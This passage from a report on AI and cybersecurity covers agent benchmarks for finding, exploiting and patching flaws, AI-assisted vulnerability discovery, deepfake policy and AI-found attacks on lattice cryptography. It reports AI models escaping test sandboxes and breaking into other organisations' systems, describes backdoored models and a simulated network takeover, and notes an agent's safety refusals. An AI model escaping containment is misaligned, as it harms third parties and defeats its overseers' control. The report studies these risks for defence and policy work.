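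| Custom, o3-high | 0.0% | $0 | 37.5% | 35.0% | $3,216 |

For the final version, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in December, Zhang and colleagues added custom agents with Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick. The best scores stayed the same, but the lowest Exploit score fell to 17.5% and the lowest Patch score to 25%.

The team also varied how much the agents knew about the flaw. In some Detect runs, they received its category from a standard catalogue of weaknesses. This nearly doubled the value of the flaws that the eight agents found, from $9,700 to $18,705. The value rose from $3,720 to $6,630 for Codex CLI with o3-high, but fell from $2,400 to $1,475 for Codex CLI with o4-mini, probably by chance, since each total comes from a handful of tasks. The catalogue has fewer than 1,000 categories, so an attacker or defender with enough money could give an agent each one in turn. In the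 Exploit task, where agents received the full bug report, Codex CLI with o3-high succeeded 47.5% of the time.

Memorised answers seem to explain little of the Detect results. Flaws published after the model's training data ended made up $7,920 of the $9,700. Agents mentioned the official identifier of a known vulnerability in 192 Detect runs and named the right one in 49. Only three of those 49 runs succeeded, and in all three the report title given to the agent contained the identifier.

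### Why high Patch scores do not settle the matter

The gap between attack and defence depends heavily on the software around the model. Three of the agents were much better at patching than at exploiting, but all three were commercial coding tools, and the same models did much worse at patching in the team's custom agent. The custom agent works much like the one in Cybench and was limited to 50 steps, while the coding tools had no step limit. With o3-high, the Patch score was 90% in Codex CLI and 35% in the custom agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also patched better in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but exploited better in the custom agent.

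Codex CLI has a tool that checks whether an edit is valid before applying it, which helps with patching but not much with attacks. Codex CLI also refused to continue on safety grounds in 11% to 14% of cases, which may have lowered its Exploit scores. The custom agent with o3-high refused in 0.37% of cases.

Most of the difference in patching came from side effects. The custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 34 patches that stopped the attack, but ten of them broke something else. Codex CLI with o4-mini wrote 39 such patches, and only three broke something else. A patch that passes may still damage functions that the team's invariants do not cover.

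Patch also begins after the hardest part of a defender's job, because the agent is told which flaw to fix. In 2025, the best agent could find only one flaw in eight without help. The Exploit task resembles a common kind of attack, in which someone reads a published bug report and attacks systems whose owners have not yet installed the fix. These attackers often have plenty of time. Dawn Song, a co-author of BountyBench, said in a November 2025 talk that hospitals take an average of 471 days to install fixes (Song (2025), in *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*). Writing patches faster does little to protect a hospital with that long a delay. According to an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, defenders in some cases have only days to deal with a flaw after it is disclosed.

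Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Their paper surveys research and reports of real attacks, and rates AI's effect on each stage of attack and defence. Criminals were already using AI widely for deception such as phishing and deepfakes, but most AI attacks on software had appeared only in research. Defenders were using AI to detect threats but much less to repair flaws, and the team found no work on using it to install fixes. Zhang and Song co-authored both this paper and BountyBench, so the paper is not an independent check on BountyBench.

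Guo and colleagues gave three reasons for their forecast: the same AI skills often help both attackers and defenders, attackers need only one working flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them, and defence tends to cost more. They thought the balance could later shift towards defenders, and recommended giving defenders early access to new models. Song, in her talk, put more hope in using AI to write software with a mathematical proof that it is secure, which would reduce the need for patches.

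The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because attackers usually have to complete several steps after they get in, and each step gives defenders a chance to notice them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update set out both arguments and called the future balance unclear. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, concluded that AI had historically helped defenders but that future models could favour attackers. In an Institute for Security and Technology survey of specialists, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 57% said AI was helping attackers more in the near term, while more than eight in ten thought it very likely to improve every defensive skill listed.

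### Finding flaws in real software in 2026

The low Detect scores were soon out of date. CyberGym, another benchmark from Song's group, contains more than 1,500 known vulnerabilities in widely used C and C++ programs. Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced about 18% of them in mid-2025, and Sonnet 4.5 reproduced about 28% that September, or 67% when Anthropic allowed 30 attempts at each. The group's agents also found 35 previously unknown flaws, often for a few dollars each.

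*CRSBench Results*, from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers newer models that had to find a flaw before fixing it. Five agents worked on the same 51 vulnerabilities, with three attempts at each. Claude Code with Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, found 47 and fixed 42. The weakest agent, Claude Code with the smaller Haiku 4.5, found 23 and fixed 16. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 94% of the flaws it found but found only 61%. The agents still differed mainly in how many flaws they found. Finding also cost far more than fixing, at $10.91 per attempt against $1.19 for Opus 4.6.

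These flaws crash a program, which is easier to recognise than the missing permission check in Lunary, so 92% on CRSBench is not directly comparable with 12.5% on BountyBench. But results outside benchmarks also show that AI had become much better at finding flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities within a month.

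In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used the public record of vulnerabilities to study what this access changed. He compared 13 organisations in the programme mainly with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to those firms, the Glasswing group more than doubled its disclosures, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. The group took no longer than before to fix reported flaws, although some had feared that the extra findings would overwhelm the people who had to repair them.

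The share of the group's flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but the number exploited did not change. The share fell because more flaws were disclosed, so the result is better evidence that disclosure caused no wave of attacks than that attacks became rarer.

The programme also affected the bug bounty market from which BountyBench took its prices. Independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview. Those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Bounties set when people did nearly all the searching may not reflect the value of flaws that a model can find cheaply.

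Glasswing gave defenders the kind of head start that Guo and colleagues had recommended, so it does not show who gains when both sides have equally strong models. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. Mosk's data cover when a company released a fix, not when its customers installed it, so the delay that Song described in hospitals may not have shortened.

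## Public positions on AI, security and policy, 2019 to 2026

### Deepfakes and fake people

In 2019, Boneh, Grotto and colleagues wrote the essay *How Relevant is the Turing Test in the Age of Sophisbots?* They imagined a "sophisbot", a program that poses as a person online, with a face and a personality, and holds almost any number of conversations at once. Its owner could use it to promote a candidate, harass a teenager or talk someone into a bad financial decision. Nobody had built such a bot yet, but software could already write fake Yelp reviews that readers found as useful as real ones.

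Long before machine learning, forged letters from 1777 made George Washington appear to regret the war against Britain. Boneh and colleagues worried that machine learning would increase the scale of forgery. They expected it to make convincing fakes cheap to mass-produce, as e-mail had made it cheap to send junk mail to millions of people.

They considered three technical defences and found all of them weak. One was to detect fakes by their flaws, such as faces that never blink. The leading generators of the time were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two models against each other. One makes fake images, the other tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. Forgers can therefore train against a new detector, so one that looks for missing blinks soon leads to deepfakes that blink. GANs have since become less popular, but the argument still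 holds because forgers can train other generators against a detector too. To do this, they need enough information about the detector, as attackers did with ad blockers.

Another defence was to give every camera a secret key for signing its videos, so that anyone could check where a video came from and whether someone had altered it. Managing the keys would be difficult, and ordinary edits such as cropping would invalidate a simple signature. A forger could also play a fake video on a screen and film it with an approved camera, which would sign it as genuine.

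The most extreme defence against deepfakes was for public figures to film every minute of their lives with a camera that signs and timestamps the footage. They could then disprove a fake, but only after it had spread, and the loss of privacy might be worse than the deepfakes.

Boneh and colleagues concluded that there was probably no robust technological defence against fakes. They also noted that people look for material that confirms their opinions. To develop policy proposals, they listed the groups involved in making and spreading fakes and asked what would change each group's behaviour.

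| Group | Proposal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Promise not to depict rivals in deepfakes; campaign committees withhold money from those who break the promise | Some would refuse or cheat |
| People who make deepfakes | Damages for defamation, and criminal penalties | Many hide their identity or could not pay |
| Developers of deepfake software | Add a signature to everything the software produces, or be liable for what users make with it | Software without signatures would still be available |
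| App stores | Refuse software that does not sign its output | Users could get it elsewhere |
| Platforms | Publish their principles for handling complaints, which the Federal Trade Commission could then enforce; label known fakes | Platforms cannot find every fake, and people may trust unlabelled ones more |
| Educators | Teach engineers about policy and ethics, and the public about digital media | Correcting false beliefs with facts often has little effect |

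They thought politicians might agree to the promise out of self-interest, since most would rather campaign without fabrications on either side. They did not expect any of these measures to stop a determined forger, but together the measures could deter casual forgers and make forgery harder for the rest.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI published a shorter version for policymakers, *Preparing for the Age of Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Boneh, Grotto and colleagues, 2020). It adds a way to trace a fake to the model that made it. Generative models start from random numbers, called a seed, and one of its four authors had helped show that investigators might identify the model by examining its possible seeds. A model's owner could also keep a record of every seed used, as evidence that the model had not made a particular fake.

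The brief also suggests that governments could criminalize using GANs "in any context". Taken literally, this would outlaw the medical and artistic uses that the brief praises. The essay mentioned penalties only for malicious deepfakes, so the broader wording may be a mistake from shortening the essay.

### What Boneh has said himself

Boneh has made few public statements about AI in his own name, and most of them are about technology. One of the longest is in *AI x crypto*, an a16z crypto podcast from when GPT-4 was a leading model. Boneh advises the firm, which invests in some of the companies mentioned in the episode.

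Boneh was most interested in zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a customer pays for answers from GPT-4 and wants to be sure they don't come from a cheaper model. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model without revealing it. It then returns each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it. Slalom had addressed the same problem in 2018, but its users had to trust an enclave. He also suggested that a bank could use such proofs to show that it judged every loan application with the same model. That model might still be unfair, and he called proving fairness in this way a "wonderful open problem".

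He raised a similar concern about paying someone else to train a model. The trainer could return one that passes every test but has a backdoor that makes it fail badly on one particular input. Stanford's 2026 slides *AI security*, for a course Boneh had lectured on a year earlier, describe one possible check, in which an auditor repeats the training and compares the results. But honest training can produce different models on different chips, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The trainer therefore records which way the uncertain roundings went, which takes only a few megabytes, and the auditor rounds the same way.

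In his lecture *Security of AI systems*, Boneh (2025) showed students the main stages of machine learning, from collecting data to using the finished model, and told them that "every one of these steps can be attacked".

About two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, Boneh interviewed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for a course on the security of AI systems. Boneh mostly asked questions, but the transcript, *AI & Cybersecurity*, also includes some of his opinions. He distinguished "security for AI" (protecting AI systems) from "AI for security" (using AI to protect other software). When Altman said that AI would matter a great deal for cyberattacks, Boneh replied that people think of attackers first, but that developers would now use AI to test their code and fix its flaws before releasing it. The evidence at the time did not yet support this, as Detect scores on BountyBench were low.

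Boneh also said that he no longer wrote code himself, but wrote an outline and had ChatGPT or a similar tool turn it into a program. He estimated that the results were about 95% correct and said that "you always have to kind of read over the code". His earlier study with Perry also suggested that AI-generated code needs checking. He guessed that computer science students would still have to learn basic programming, just as children learn to multiply even though they have calculators.

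In December 2025, Boneh pointed out that testing before release does not help with software already in use. He made the point when the Wall Street Journal wrote about ARTEMIS, an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities in networks. He had co-authored the study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). According to *AI Hackers Are Coming Dangerously Close to Beating Humans* (2025), Slashdot's summary of the newspaper article, he said that a large amount of software had been released without being checked by language models and could now be at risk.

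The team had run ARTEMIS against ten professional testers on Stanford's engineering network, and it did better than nine of them. It cost just under $60 an hour, while professionals typically charge $2,000 to $2,500 a day. About 18% of its reports were false alarms, and it missed an obvious flaw on a web page that most of the professionals found. But it found a flaw on an outdated page that ordinary browsers could not display, because it read the page with a command-line tool.

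### The October 2026 letter on containment

Boneh was one of 420 scientists who signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). Several organisations had disclosed that their AI models had got out of poorly secured test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. People disagreed over whether to blame the models' behaviour or careless security. The signatories argued that both needed work, and that researchers should make models more predictable while organisations built stronger sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach).

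They made three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models with hacking skills should contain them securely at once, and at first should keep them disconnected from the internet by default.
- An international body should set standards for safely giving such models more access, and should record and track failures of containment.
- Organisations should have to report such failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

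If applied strictly, the first recommendation would rule out tests like the ARTEMIS study, which needed a working network. The signatories accepted that models would sometimes need more access and wanted the international body to work out how to allow it. The letter is a joint position, so Boneh's signature does not show how much weight he gives each part.

### CIRG and the lattice result

AI also began to produce results in cryptography, Boneh's original field. In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks that its Claude Mythos model had found (Green, 2026, *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*). One was on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other was on a shortened version of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. Cryptographers study shortened versions to find out how much safety margin the full cipher has.

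On 16 November, Anthropic privately shared results on lattice cryptography with several cryptographers. By the end of the month, rumours were spreading online that AI companies had broken important encryption. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) became public on 29 November. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the group but said it was independent of the company. CIRG lists Boneh and Matthew Green among its members, who serve in a personal capacity. At its launch, the group had not explained how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority.

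The next day CIRG published its first statement, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It concerns post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption and signature schemes designed to withstand future quantum computers that could break the public-key systems in common use today. Many of these schemes rely on lattices.

A lattice is a regular grid of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in hundreds. Lattice cryptography usually turns this into a problem about equations with small errors, called learning with errors (LWE). Suppose the secret is x = 3 and y = 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 17, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts. Then 2x + 7y = 41, which leaves 7, and 4x + y = 17, which leaves 0. The system's owner adds small errors, here 1 and −1, and publishes 8 and 16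 instead. Solving the published equations in the usual way gives x = 4 and y = 0, which is not the secret. Real systems use hundreds of unknowns, and an attacker who does not know the errors has no practical way to recover the secret.

In an unstructured lattice, the numbers that multiply the unknowns are all independent. A structured lattice arranges them in square blocks. Each column of a block is the previous column shifted down one place, and the number that wraps around to the top changes sign. A block with 256 rows needs 256 numbers instead of 65,536, so keys are smaller and calculations faster, but the pattern may help an attacker. The US standards body NIST based its main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, on module lattices, which combine several such blocks.

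Anthropic's main result is a quantum attack on certain module-lattice problems that runs in quasi-polynomial time. A polynomial-time attack might take n³ steps on a problem of size n, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. An exponential-time attack might take 2^n steps, so doubling n squares the work. Quasi-polynomial time lies between the two, and the number of steps is roughly n raised to a multiple of log n. For very large n, that is far less work than exponential time requires, but the multiple can be so large that the attack is useless at ordinary sizes.

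In an illustrative example with invented figures, the older attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes n^(20·log₂ n), which equals 2^(20·(log₂ n)²).

| n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1280 |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^2880 |
| 8,192 | 2^4096 | 2^3380 |
| 65,536 | 2^32768 | 2^5120 |

The new attack becomes faster than the older one at a size between 4,096 and 8,192, where both are infeasible. At 256, the block size in the NIST standards, the older attack is much faster. The real attack has the same problem. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An improvement that halved the exponent would still leave more than 2^500 operations. The attack also needs a large quantum computer, on which each operation requires far more resources than on an ordinary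 computer.

The design of the standards also limits the new attack. The attack's advantage appears as the blocks grow, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size at 256 and use more blocks for higher security, which makes the attack slower.

The result still weakens the case for structured lattices, because it shows that an attacker can exploit their structure and that larger blocks would add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expected the attack to improve soon and said the key question was whether the improvements would affect systems in use. The group distinguished this attack from recent ones on structured lattices that need no quantum computer. Those attacks are only slightly faster than exponential and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard some logic problems are.

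Anthropic had found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them. CIRG regarded this as meaningful evidence that these systems would resist quantum computers. A failed search is stronger evidence the more thorough it was, and CIRG also asked AI companies to report how thoroughly they had searched.

### CIRG's recommendations

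CIRG advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. Quantum computers would need far fewer resources to break today's systems than to run the new attack on the replacements, so waiting would leave organisations with weaker protection for longer. CIRG also advised those adopting the NIST standards to choose the highest security level each application can support.

The group's other technical advice was meant to limit the damage if one design fails. The group encouraged organisations to combine schemes that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break all of them, and to build systems that let them replace a single scheme quickly. It also strongly recommended that NIST and other standards bodies prioritise standardising more public-key systems with diverse designs, even if these are less efficient. Today's main post-quantum standards share the structure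 that the new attack exploits, so combining two of them would give little protection against a better version of that attack.

CIRG urged AI companies to work with cryptographers and share which attacks they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Researchers seldom publish failed attacks, even though cryptographers trust a cipher partly because attacks on it have failed. CIRG also used AI in its own review to make the attack more efficient and estimate the resources it would need.

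The statement gives the group's position and does not identify the views of individual members, including Boneh.

### The separate weaknesses disclosed in December

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told those who run or supply national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The agency said that leading AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The advice came shortly before a 1 January deadline under CNSA 2.0, the agency's set of approved algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, then urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible.

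Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI gave more detail in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. Organisations are replacing the systems that have the December weaknesses with the kind that the lattice result concerns.

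The companies did not name the affected systems. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, a widely used public-key system, was affected. Elliptic curves are also the basis of the pairings Boneh became known for. If Prince was right, the older systems were more vulnerable than some experts had expected. Days earlier, Schneier (2026) had suggested in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that the newer lattice systems would be easier targets for AI than RSA, because cryptographers had studied them for less time.

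Schneier had also stressed that a major mathematical result may be a long way from breaking real communications. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) reports that US authorities judged that the December weaknesses posed no immediate and widespread threat, and that British officials also saw no immediate threat. This is compatible with the NSA's urgency, because adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and a future break would expose secrets sent today. Replacing cryptography also takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing theirs in several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

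Outsiders cannot check any of these assessments, because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner whose company sells encryption products, supported caution about disclosure but opposed slowing the research, since adversaries could make the same discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement and said they were strengthening the safeguards on their public and internal models to prevent people from using them to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.
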